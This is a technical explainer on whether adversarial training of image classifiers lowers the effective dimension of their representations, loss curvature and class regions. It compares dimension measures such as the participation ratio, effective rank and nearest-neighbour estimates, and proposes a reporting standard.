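# Does Adversarial Training Reduce the Effective Dimension of Learned Representations, and Why Would It?

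## What adversarial training does and what the claim says

Adversarial training makes neural networks, mostly image classifiers, harder to fool. Ordinary training adjusts a network to label the training images correctly. Adversarial training first alters each image slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and then adjusts the network to label the altered images correctly. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, still describe it as the standard defence for neural networks. They also point out that its success is usually measured by a single number, accuracy under attack, and that two networks with similar scores can arrange their internal data quite differently.

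A recurring claim is that adversarial training lowers a network's "effective dimension", which loosely means that fewer directions matter. This is closer to three claims than one, because researchers have counted directions in the network's parameters, in its activations and in the space of possible inputs, and these counts need not agree.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier mislabel it. The changes they found were hardly visible, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with an original and an altered picture of a panda. The two look the same to a person, but the network labels only the original "panda".

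Much of the work on images defines a small change as one that keeps the change to every input value under a cap. Researchers call this cap the perturbation budget and write it ε. The L∞ norm measures a change by its largest entry, so the budget is a limit on that norm. The running example here is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, which an ordinary image file stores in steps of 1/255 of the full range. A budget of 8/255 lets each number move by up to eight steps, about 3 per cent of the range. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) calls this the most common setting for CIFAR.

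*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such a change can matter. The cap on each pixel is fixed, but the total effect of a coordinated change grows with the number of pixels. Suppose a unit multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight of size 0.01 and adds up the products. If each input moves by 8/255 in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or just under 1. If the inputs move by the same amount in random directions, most of the effects cancel and the sum typically changes by about 0.02.

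### The training objective and the attack inside it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem nested in another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss, which is high when the network does badly. The inner part finds the perturbation δ, within the budget, that gives the highest loss. The outer part finds the parameters that keep the average of those worst losses low.

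For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training relies on an approximation, most often projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is a white-box attack, which in the terms of Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, means that the attacker may use everything about the model, including its gradients. It runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
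2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in the harmful direction.
4. Put any value that has left its permitted window back on the window's edge (this is the "projection").
5. Repeat from step 2.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. A colour value that starts at 120 can therefore move between 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 125, two upward steps carry it to 127 and then to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. By the third step the other pixels have moved too, and the gradient for this one may have changed sign, in which case it drops to 126. Seven steps of 2 can cover 14 of the window's 16 units, which leaves the attack room to reverse direction.

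Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single-step attack of size ε, which takes less computation than PGD, and weighted the loss on clean and attacked images equally. Mądry and colleagues train only on the attacked images. They attack a batch, take an ordinary gradient step on the parameters, then attack the next batch against the updated network. Danskin's theorem says that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for improving the outer problem. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, because common network units have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. The procedure is instead justified by the fall in adversarial loss seen in practice.

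The same gap affects evaluation. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under attack. Ideally, an image would count only if the network labels it correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An attack can miss a perturbation that works, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on that ideal, as Salvatore and colleagues note.

TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for how much the output changes under attack. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this penalty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of label probabilities are. The attack searches for the point where the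 output differs most from the output on the clean image, without using the true label. A weight on the penalty sets how much clean accuracy to trade for stability. The term "adversarially trained" therefore covers networks trained with different objectives, and a finding about one kind may not hold for another.

### Representations and their eigenvalues

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that is its representation of the image. In a ResNet-18, a common image network, the layer just before the output produces 512 numbers, so each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space and a test set of 10,000 images becomes a cloud of 10,000 points. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activate a random direction in this space looked as closely related as those that most strongly activate a single unit,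 which is a reason to study the cloud rather than single units.

In a tilted, disc-shaped cloud of points in three dimensions, all three coordinates vary, so counting the coordinates that vary gives three. But two numbers fix a point's place on the disc, leaving only a small correction for thickness. The covariance matrix shows this. Its entry for each pair of coordinates is the average, over all points, of the product of the two coordinates' deviations from their means, so the matrix is 3 × 3 (512 × 512 for the ResNet). Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, two in the plane of the disc and one through its thickness, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the cloud along its eigenvector.

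For the disc, the eigenvalues might be 9, 9 and 0.01. If the disc narrows into a cigar shape, they might become 9, 0.1 and 0.01. According to *No Free Efficiency* (2026), the effective dimension is about k when variance is spread evenly over k directions, and about 1 when one direction dominates. Formulas for reducing the eigenvalues to a single number differ in how much weight they give the small ones.

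However, a direction with little variance can still be important. Suppose the cats lie on one face of the disc and the dogs on the other. The thin direction then determines the label while holding less than 0.1 per cent of the variance, and the next layer can use it by giving it a large weight. So a drop or rise in effective dimension does not by itself show that the network has lost or gained information it uses.

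### Three claims under one name

The parameter version of the claim concerns how the loss changes with the network's weights. In a trained network, some changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, while many others barely affect it. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measure the curvature along its eigenvectors. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, count the directions whose curvature is large relative to a chosen constant. They interpret this count as the number of parameters that the data have determined, because many values would do equally well along the flat directions. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, apply this count to adversarial training and conclude that such training "simplifies the model's internal structure".

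In the activation version of the claim, the cloud of representations flattens, so that fewer directions hold most of its variance. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) examines this version in a 512-dimensional penultimate layer and argues the reverse, that adversarial training uses more dimensions. This is plausible. Mądry and colleagues drew points of two classes that a straight line separates. If a box around each point represents its permitted perturbations, the line cuts through some of the boxes, and a boundary that avoids them all has to bend. A network may well need more directions to represent this more complicated boundary.

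The third version of the claim is about the network's inputs rather than its interior. A class region is the set of all inputs to which the network gives a class with confidence above a threshold. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) define it this way in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, as do Salvatore and colleagues, who usually set the threshold at 0.9. The possible inputs include every arrangement of pixel values, so a region can contain static as well as photographs. The claim is that adversarial training makes class regions smaller or thinner. These are different properties, since a large sheet of paper is thinner than a marble but can have more volume. Fort and colleagues measure thinness with random flat slices. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always meets a given plane (1 + 2 = 3) and almost always misses another line (1 + 1 < 3). The dimension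 of the smallest slice that reliably hits a region therefore indicates how many dimensions the region has.

The three counts need not change together. For example, a network might have two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Each input feeds one hidden unit, which multiplies it by a weight. The output multiplies each hidden unit by a second weight and adds the results. The correct output is x₁ + x₂. In version A, the weights on the first path are 10 and then 0.1, and both weights on the second path are 1. In version B, all four weights are 1.

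| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |
| Variances of the two hidden units | 100 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Directions holding nearly all activation variance | 1 | 2 |
| Non-zero curvatures of the loss (half the squared error) | 100.01 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Curvatures above a cut-off of 10 | 1 | 0 |

Each curvature is the sum of the squares of the two weights on its path. From A to B, the activation count rises from one to two and the parameter count falls from one to zero. Any region of input space that depends only on the output is the same for both networks, because they compute the same function. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that such rescaling changes the Hessian count, so they compare only models with the same parameterisation. That rule still allows a comparison of A and B, which share an architecture and differ only in their weights.

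Class regions can also change without any change in the activations that precede the classifier's final scores. Halving those scores before they are converted to probabilities leaves every predicted label the same but lowers confidence, so fewer inputs fall above 0.9.

### Whether the dimension falls, and why it would

To test whether adversarial training reduces dimension, we therefore have to specify which object's dimension we mean and how we measure it, then compare networks that differ as little as possible except in how they were trained.

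Even if adversarial training does lower effective dimension, the drop may be unrelated to robustness. Khachaturov and Mullins state that their findings establish no direct causal relationship. Low dimension might cause robustness, in which case forcing a network into fewer dimensions by some other route, without attacked images, should make it more robust. It might instead be a result of robustness. Robust networks would then show it however they became robust, but imposing low dimension on a network would not make it more robust. Or it might be a by-product of something else that adversarial training does, such as leaving the network with a worse fit to its training data. In that case, a standard network stopped early, at a similarly poor fit, would show the same low dimension without being any harder to fool.

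The main explanations on offer are these:

- Class regions that fill nearly all of input space put every image close to every class, so robustness requires regions of lower dimension (the hypothesis of Salvatore and colleagues).
- Training discards non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, and the directions that encoded them go too.
- Training makes the network's output smoother around each image, which TRADES does by design, and a smoother function varies in fewer directions.
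- Adversarially trained networks are less confident, so any region defined by a fixed confidence threshold shrinks.
- The task is harder and the network does not finish fitting it, a risk that Goodfellow and colleagues already saw for models that underfit, so the data determine fewer directions.

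## Choosing a measure of dimension and computing it

To measure the dimension of activations, or of samples from a class region, researchers start with a table with one row per input and one column per coordinate. They commonly compute a dimension from this table in one of four ways. Three use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the fourth uses the distances between neighbouring points. The four can disagree about which of two networks has the higher dimension, and by how much. The Hessian count from the previous section and Gaussian width, which measures how wide a set is in random directions, are computed differently.

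### Three counts from the eigenvalues

Let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue, λ₂ the next, and so on. The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly k. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count. Adding a tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by 1 but barely changes the participation ratio. Because the formula squares the eigenvalues, the result depends mostly on how evenly the leading directions share the variance.

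The number of components to 95 per cent of variance, κ, comes from adding up eigenvalues from the largest down and stopping when the sum reaches 95 per cent of the total:

$$\kappa = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i \ge 0.95\sum_i \lambda_i\Big\}$$

κ can be the same even when the leading directions share their variance very differently. It is 9 when one direction has 87 per cent of the variance and eight have 1 per cent each, and also when nine have 10.6 per cent each. If the leading eigenvalues together fall short of the threshold, κ depends heavily on the small ones. The threshold is a convention. *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (2020) uses 99 per cent, while *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) repeats its analysis at 90, 95 and 99 per cent.

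Effective rank comes from Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*. Divide each eigenvalue by the total to get its share pᵢ, compute the entropy of the shares, and take the exponential:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal, so the result ranges from 1, for a single direction, to the rank of the matrix. Small eigenvalues affect this measure more than the participation ratio, because a share of 0.001 adds 0.007 to the entropy but only 0.000001 to the sum of squares in the participation ratio.

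Roy and Vetterli defined effective rank for the singular values of any matrix, so it can be computed from different matrices. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) uses the covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues. The singular values of the centred activation table are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, and taking square roots brings large and small values closer together. Below, "effective rank" means the covariance version unless otherwise stated.

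### A worked example in which the measures disagree

The two spectra here are invented for illustration. Both have 512 eigenvalues, matching the width of the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18. Spectrum A has nine eigenvalues of 10 and 503 of 0.005. Nine suits CIFAR-10 because the means of its ten classes span at most nine dimensions around their common centre. Spectrum B has one eigenvalue of 50, eight of 5 and 503 of 0.05. In both spectra, the nine largest eigenvalues add up to 90.

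For spectrum A, the total variance is 90 + 2.515 = 92.515 and the squared variances add up to about 900, so the participation ratio is 92.515² / 900 = 9.5. The first eight components hold 86 per cent of the variance and the first nine hold 97 per cent, so κ = 9. The nine large shares contribute 2.164 to the entropy and the 503 small ones contribute 0.267, so the effective rank is exp(2.431) = 11.4.

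For spectrum B, the total is 115.15 and the squares add up to about 2,701, so the participation ratio is 4.9. The first nine components hold 78 per cent of the variance. Reaching 95 per cent takes another 19.4 units, and each further component adds 0.05, so 388 more components are needed and κ = 397. The entropy is 0.362 + 1.090 + 1.691 = 3.143, which gives an effective rank of 23.2.

From A to B, the participation ratio roughly halves, the effective rank doubles and κ rises 44-fold. This happens because B's leading variance is concentrated in one direction and its tail is ten times heavier than A's. The middle rows of this table show one change at a time.

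| Spectrum | Participation ratio | κ | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 9 | 11.4 |
| A with B's nine leading eigenvalues | 3.2 | 9 | 6.4 |
| A with B's tail | 14.7 | 397 | 36.6 |
| B | 4.9 | 397 | 23.2 |

Concentrating the leading variance lowers the participation ratio and the effective rank but does not change κ. A heavier tail raises all three. When both happen, whether a measure rises or falls depends on how much weight it gives to each.

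Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, puts the participation ratio and the effective rank into one family, built on a generalised entropy due to Rényi:

$$N_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The higher the order q, the more the large eigenvalues dominate. Order 0 counts the non-zero eigenvalues, the limit at order 1 is the effective rank, order 2 is the participation ratio, and infinite order depends only on the largest eigenvalue's share of the total. From A to B, the dimension stays at 512 at order 0, rises from 11.4 to 23.2 at order 1, falls from 9.5 to 4.9 at order 2, and falls from 9.3 to 2.3 at infinite order. For describing data in general, Del Giudice recommends order 1, with order 2 as a conservative estimate, and considers infinite order too insensitive for most purposes. For adversarial training, the better choice depends on whether the explanation being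 tested implies a change in the leading directions or in the tail.

Changing the threshold in κ has a similar effect to changing the order q. With a threshold of 50 per cent instead of 95, the count falls from 5 for A to 3 for B. Conventions can also change the size of a result without changing its direction. The effective rank would rise from about 167 for A to about 381 for B if it were computed from the singular values of the activation table.

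The result on activations that points against the claim comes from *The Easy Path to Robustness*, which reports κ = 12 for a ResNet-18 with standard training and κ = 143 for one trained with TRADES. The increase means that more components are needed to reach 95 per cent of the variance, but it doesn't show whether the participation ratio rose or fell.

### Dimension from nearest neighbours

Measures based on eigenvalues treat a cloud of points as if it were an ellipsoid. If a flat sheet is rolled up like a Swiss roll, its points vary in three directions, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because two numbers are enough to locate a point on the sheet. Effective dimension can be higher or lower than intrinsic dimension. Del Giudice's examples include solid ellipsoids that all have an intrinsic dimension of 3 but effective ranks from 3 down to 1.5.

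Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimate intrinsic dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power d. In high dimensions the count grows so fast that the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. If μ is the ratio of the second distance to the first, and the density is roughly constant out to the second neighbour, the share of points with a ratio below μ is

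$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\ln\big(1 - F(\mu)\big) = d\,\ln\mu$$

The calculation follows from the second form:

1. For each point, find the distances to its two nearest neighbours and divide the larger by the smaller.
2. Sort the N ratios and give the i-th one the cumulative share i/N.
3. Discard the 10 per cent of points with the largest ratios.
4. Plot −ln(1 − share) against ln(ratio) and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

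Step 3 protects the fit from outliers. On a heavy-tailed test set of 20 dimensions, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 6.05 using all the points and 22.16 after discarding some. On a Swiss roll of 2,500 points, they estimated 2.01 either way.

The estimate depends only on each point's immediate surroundings. It does not change if the whole cloud grows or shrinks, and with enough samples it does not depend on how unequally the directions share the variance. Noise can therefore inflate it, because a direction with very little spread counts in full once neighbouring points are close enough together for that spread to matter. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to a two-dimensional plane. With about 1,000 points they still measured 2, but the estimate rose as they added more. They therefore recommend repeating the calculation on random subsamples of different sizes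 and looking for a range over which the estimate stays constant. For handwritten twos from the MNIST collection, it levelled off at 13.4 between 300 and 500 images, and the full set of 1,032 would have given too high an estimate.

Chun and colleagues later confirmed the problem with noise, finding that the two-nearest-neighbour method gave estimates well above the true local dimension on noisy synthetic data. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, extended the method to use ratios of distances to farther neighbours, which makes it more robust to noise and shows how the estimated dimension changes with distance scale. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, used a related maximum-likelihood estimator with 20 neighbours by default, citing earlier evidence that it is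 more reliable on images, and also ran the two-nearest-neighbour version.

The other weakness appears in high dimensions, where there are never enough samples. Konz and Mazurowski explain that the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour shrinks as N to the power −1/d, where N is the number of samples and d is the dimension. Halving that distance takes 2ᵈ times as many samples, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions, about a million times in 20, and about 10¹⁵⁰ times in 500. If 10,000 points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the point nearest the centre is about 0.01 away in two dimensions, 0.63 away in 20, and 0.98 away in 500, where the "neighbourhood" is almost the whole ball. At such distances, part of any larger ball lies outside the set and is empty, so the number of points within distance r grows more slowly than r to the power d, which makes the dimension look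 lower than it is.

For this reason, Salvatore and colleagues report their nearest-neighbour figures for class regions as lower bounds. Such estimates are usually too low, but not always. Noise raises the estimate, and Facco and colleagues report overestimates for some sets with sharp boundaries, in tests that went up to 20 dimensions.

On real data, either the participation ratio or the nearest-neighbour estimate can be the larger. For the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class, Salvatore and colleagues measured a participation ratio of about 10 and a nearest-neighbour dimension of about 20. For samples from a standard network's class region, the participation ratio was about 3,060 and the nearest-neighbour dimension was at least 500. Natural images probably vary in several directions too weakly to change the participation ratio much. The region's samples spread almost evenly over the 3,072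 input dimensions, a case that the participation ratio handles well but the nearest-neighbour method does not.

### What goes into the table

A researcher has to decide which activations to collect before computing their dimension. Several of the choices involved can change the result as much as the choice of measure can.

The first choice is which layer to measure, because dimension changes with depth. In Llama 3, a language model, Chun and colleagues found that it rises towards the middle layers and then falls. A result from the penultimate layer may therefore not hold for earlier layers. Early layers in an image network also require a choice about pooling, since they produce a grid of values for each channel. With 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, flattening gives 65,536 coordinates per image, while averaging over the grid gives 64. A third option is to treat every grid position as a separate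 sample with 64 coordinates, in which case the measured dimension describes patches rather than images. Because the maximum dimension and what counts as a sample depend on this choice, a comparison only makes sense between networks treated the same way.

If each network is measured on the kind of input it trained on, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the attack. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) found a higher local dimension around attacked images than around clean ones, with a larger gap in deeper layers. Since noise can inflate nearest-neighbour estimates, such a gap needs a control with random perturbations of the same size. Ma and colleagues included such noisy images when they trained a detector on these estimates. The cleanest design measures both networks on clean images, then both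 on attacked images, with attacks generated separately for each network at the same budget.

The measured dimension can also differ between training and test images. Late in training, the final-layer features of each class tend to gather at one point, an effect called neural collapse, which may be more complete for training images than for new ones. Test images are therefore the safer default for a claim about how a network represents images in general. A large gap in dimension between the two sets suggests that the measurement depends on how well the network fitted its training data.

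Pooling all the classes mixes two kinds of variation, the differences between class means and the spread within each class. Suppose the nine large eigenvalues of spectrum A come entirely from differences between class means, and the 503 small ones from an identical spread within every class. The participation ratio is 9.5 for the pooled data but 503 for each class alone, although the within-class spread holds less than 3 per cent of the total variance. Multiplying every activation by the same constant leaves all four measures unchanged, so a class can shrink almost to a point without any change in its measured dimension. Studies should therefore report the amount of variance as well as the dimension.

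Computing the covariance matrix requires centring the data, which means subtracting each coordinate's average over the inputs. Many network units never output a value below zero, so their averages can be large. Without centring, the vector of averages adds a direction with a very large eigenvalue. For A, a vector of averages with a squared length of 1,000, in a direction outside the nine leading ones, would cut the participation ratio from 9.5 to about 1.2.

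Whether to rescale the units is more a matter of judgement. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) standardises every unit to a variance of 1 before finding the components, which is equivalent to using the correlation matrix. A unit that barely varies then carries as much weight as one that varies strongly. In the two-unit network from the previous section, version A had variances of 100 and 1, for a participation ratio of 1.02, and version B had equal variances, for a ratio of 2. After standardising, both have a ratio of 2. Standardising is useful if a unit's scale is arbitrary because the next layer can undo it, but harmful if adversarial training works by scaling down some units, since the standardised measure would miss that change. Del Giudice advises deciding whether differences in scale are meaningful and, in any case, specifying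 which matrix the eigenvalues come from.

The same study of ResNet-18 also counts how many components are needed for classification. It trains simple classifiers on the first d components, in order of variance, and finds the smallest d that reaches 90 per cent of the best accuracy at that layer. This count can show when most of the variance is irrelevant to the label. However, a low-variance direction that is important for classification raises the count only because it comes late in the order.

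### Bias from samples and noise

A covariance matrix estimated from P images has at most P − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, so measuring a κ of 397 requires at least 398 images. Even with more images, the large sample eigenvalues come out too large and the small ones too small, which makes the effective rank and the participation ratio too low.

For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derived an approximate rule. With P inputs and Q recorded units,

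$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

The rule assumes that all three quantities are large and that the activation vectors have similar lengths. The term in Q matters for brain recordings, which reach only some of the neurons. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit in the layer, so that term drops out. Suppose two networks have true participation ratios of 50 and 200. Measured on 100 images, their ratios come out at about 33 and 67, which shrinks a fourfold difference to a twofold one. On 1,000 images, the number of test images in one CIFAR-10 class, they come out at about 48 and 167. The bias is greater for the network with the higher dimension, so small samples understate differences between networks. Measuring networks on samples of different sizes can also create a difference where none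 exists.

Their correction removes the source of the bias. The numerator and denominator of the participation ratio are both averages of products of activations from several inputs. Products in which the same input appears twice have the wrong average, so the corrected estimator leaves them out. On synthetic data with a true dimension of 50, it recovered that value over a wide range of sample sizes. In Llama 3, with 483 sentences per language, correcting for the limited number of inputs was enough. For the effective rank, Del Giudice recommends shrinkage methods, which reduce the large eigenvalues and increase the small ones before the calculation.

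Noise works in the opposite direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of language models, points out that noise of equal strength in every direction raises the participation ratio towards the number of coordinates. In spectrum A, noise with a variance of only 0.045 per direction would raise the participation ratio from 9.5 to 14.7 and κ from 9 to 397. The amount of noise in that study also differed between the models being compared, so its effect would not necessarily cancel out. The study's remedy is to split the data behind each representation into two independent halves and use the covariance between the halves, in which independent noise averages to zero. Chun and colleagues correct for noise similarly, using two trials per input.

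An image classifier in evaluation mode usually gives the same activations every time for the same clean image, so this noise is absent. Random augmentation and attacks that start from a random point introduce it again. Running such an attack twice on each image, from independent starts, gives the two trials.

### A minimum reporting standard

A study that reports a change in dimension should give at least the following:

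1. **Networks.** The architecture, training objective, perturbation budget, clean accuracy and robust accuracy of each network, and the spread of the measured dimension over several training runs.
2. **Activations.** The layer, the number of coordinates and the method of pooling. One layer is not enough to support a claim about the whole network.
3. **Inputs.** Whether the inputs are clean or attacked, from the training or the test set, and pooled or separated by class. For attacked inputs, the attack and its budget.
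4. **Preparation.** Whether the study centred and standardised the activations, and which matrix supplied the eigenvalues or singular values.
5. **Measures.** The participation ratio and the effective rank, with κ at more than one threshold, together with the total variance and a plot of the full spectrum on a logarithmic scale.
6. **Samples.** The number of inputs, which must be the same for every network, and the result of repeating the calculation with half of them. If the answer moves, the study should use a corrected estimator or more inputs.
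7. **Nearest-neighbour estimates.** The number of neighbours, the fraction of points discarded and a curve of the estimate against sample size. If the curve is still rising at the largest sample, the study should say whether noise or a shortage of samples is the likelier cause, and should not present the last value as the dimension.

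## Checking the claim on parameters: loss curvature and kernels

Researchers have looked for a fall in parameter dimension in the curvature of the loss and in the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. The curvature results support the claim, but the published percentages come from networks that also received a second treatment designed to flatten the loss. The kernel results conflict.

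### Hessian effective dimension

The Hessian effective dimension is computed from the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₖ of the Hessian and a positive constant z:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

An eigenvalue much larger than z adds almost 1 to the sum, one equal to z adds a half, and one much smaller than z adds almost nothing. For example, with z = 1, the invented eigenvalues 100, 20, 5, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 contribute 0.990, 0.952, 0.833, 0.5, 0.091 and 0.010, for a total of 3.38.

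The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian model assigns each weight a variance, say 1/z, before any data are used. In a linear model with a noise variance of 1, if the data give the loss a curvature of λ in some direction, the variance in that direction falls to 1/(λ + z). The data have then removed a fraction λ/(λ + z) of the initial variance, and N_eff is the sum of these fractions over all directions. Maddox and colleagues trace the measure from Cleveland's work on fitting smooth curves (1979), through Gull's work on image reconstruction (1989), to David MacKay, who applied it to Bayesian neural networks in 1992. Their contribution, in 2020, was to apply it to modern deep networks. The full Hessian of such a network is too large to decompose, so they estimated N_eff for a ResNet-18 from 100 eigenvalues.

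Maddox and colleagues also tested whether the steep directions are the ones that affect a network's predictions. In a small classifier with 2,181 parameters, a change of length 10 in the 500 flattest directions left every label the same, while a change of length 0.1 in the three steepest directions moved the decision boundary substantially. Among networks with a training loss near zero, those with a lower N_eff also tended to have a lower test loss, which is the main reason for treating a low count as a sign of simplicity. They claim this only for networks that fit their training data well.

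Unlike the participation ratio and the effective rank, N_eff depends on the overall size of the eigenvalues. Dividing all six eigenvalues above by 10 lowers N_eff from 3.38 to 2.01, although their relative sizes stay the same. A drop can therefore mean that fewer directions matter, or that the loss is flatter in every direction.

The choice of z can reverse a comparison between networks. Suppose one network has three eigenvalues of 100 and another has ten eigenvalues of 1, with the rest zero in both. Their respective counts are 2.97 and 5 with z = 1, but 2.73 and 0.91 with z = 10.

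### The main evidence that the count falls

Khachaturov and Mullins applied this measure to image classifiers in three experiments. The first used ready-made networks from three families trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and five trained on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. Larger networks generally had lower counts, except for the ResNets on ImageNet and the VGG networks on CIFAR.

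They then attacked these networks with PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, using perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255, and also tested them on random noise. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy, so a network that falls from 80 per cent to 48 per cent scores 0.6. Networks with lower counts generally scored higher. But larger networks within a family tended to be more robust, so size could explain both the low counts and the high scores.

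The third experiment varied the training method. It covered a ResNet-18 and two wide residual networks, WRN-28 and WRN-34. The methods were standard training, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, TRADES, and MART, a variant that treats misclassified images differently. Khachaturov and Mullins also tested the effect of extra training data and of adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. In nearly all cases, standard training with no additions gave the highest count. These are the average reductions they report:

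| Network | With AWP | With AWP and extra data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.0% | 29.3% |
| WRN-28 | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| WRN-34 | 19.1% | 31.3% |

They also fitted straight lines relating the count to the robustness score. A count lower by 10 went with a score about 0.055 higher, or 4.4 more points of robust accuracy for a network with 80 per cent clean accuracy. The lowest R² (the share of the variation in scores that a line accounts for) was 0.73, for WRN-34.

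The fit is close, but there are two reasons for caution. First, if the fit includes standard networks, which have almost no robustness at the larger budgets, the gap between them and the robust networks could produce a high R² even if the count predicted nothing among the robust ones. Second, before plotting, Khachaturov and Mullins removed outliers, which they describe as mainly poorly pre-trained models. These models could have helped test whether adversarial training lowers dimension by making networks fit the data worse. If a poor fit to the data is enough to lower the count, some of them should have had low counts without being robust. Khachaturov and Mullins claim to show only a correlation, not a cause.

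### Why the percentages do not isolate adversarial training

All six percentages in the table are for networks trained with AWP. At each training step, AWP makes a small change to the weights that raises the loss, and trains the network to keep its loss low under that change. Near a minimum, the worst change of length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ²λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For ρ = 0.1, the increase is 0.5 if λ₁ is 100 and 0.1 if λ₁ is 20. AWP therefore favours weights around which the loss has little curvature. N_eff measures this curvature, so a lower N_eff after AWP mostly shows that AWP worked. The drop was not quite guaranteed, because AWP flattens the loss on attacked training images, while Khachaturov and Mullins measured the loss on test data.

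Khachaturov and Mullins also do not define the baseline for their reductions, which they give "relative to the baseline, on average". It could be the standard network with no additions. A 24 per cent reduction would then fit counts of 100 for standard training, 95 for adversarial training and 76 for adversarial training with AWP, in which case most of the reduction came from AWP. It would equally fit counts of 100, 78 and 76, in which case almost none of it did. Or the baseline could be the same training method without AWP, which would explain why they took an average. The 24 per cent would then be the effect of AWP alone. On either reading, the only evidence about plain adversarial training is the statement that standard training gave the highest count in nearly all cases, which supports the direction of the claim but does not give the size of the effect.

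Differences in the scale of the weights could also produce a drop of this size. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread. Doubling the weights just before such a step leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the curvature along those weights by four. Dividing all six eigenvalues in the earlier example by four would lower N_eff from 3.38 to 2.58, a drop of 24 per cent.

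Khachaturov and Mullins do not report their value of z or how many eigenvalues they computed. The number of eigenvalues matters because each positive one adds less than 1 to the estimate, so an estimate from 100 of them cannot exceed 100. In the ResNet-18 experiment by Maddox and colleagues, the estimates were between about 80 and 94. This close to the limit, a network with 100 steep directions and one with 500 could get almost the same estimate, and a real difference between training methods would look too small.

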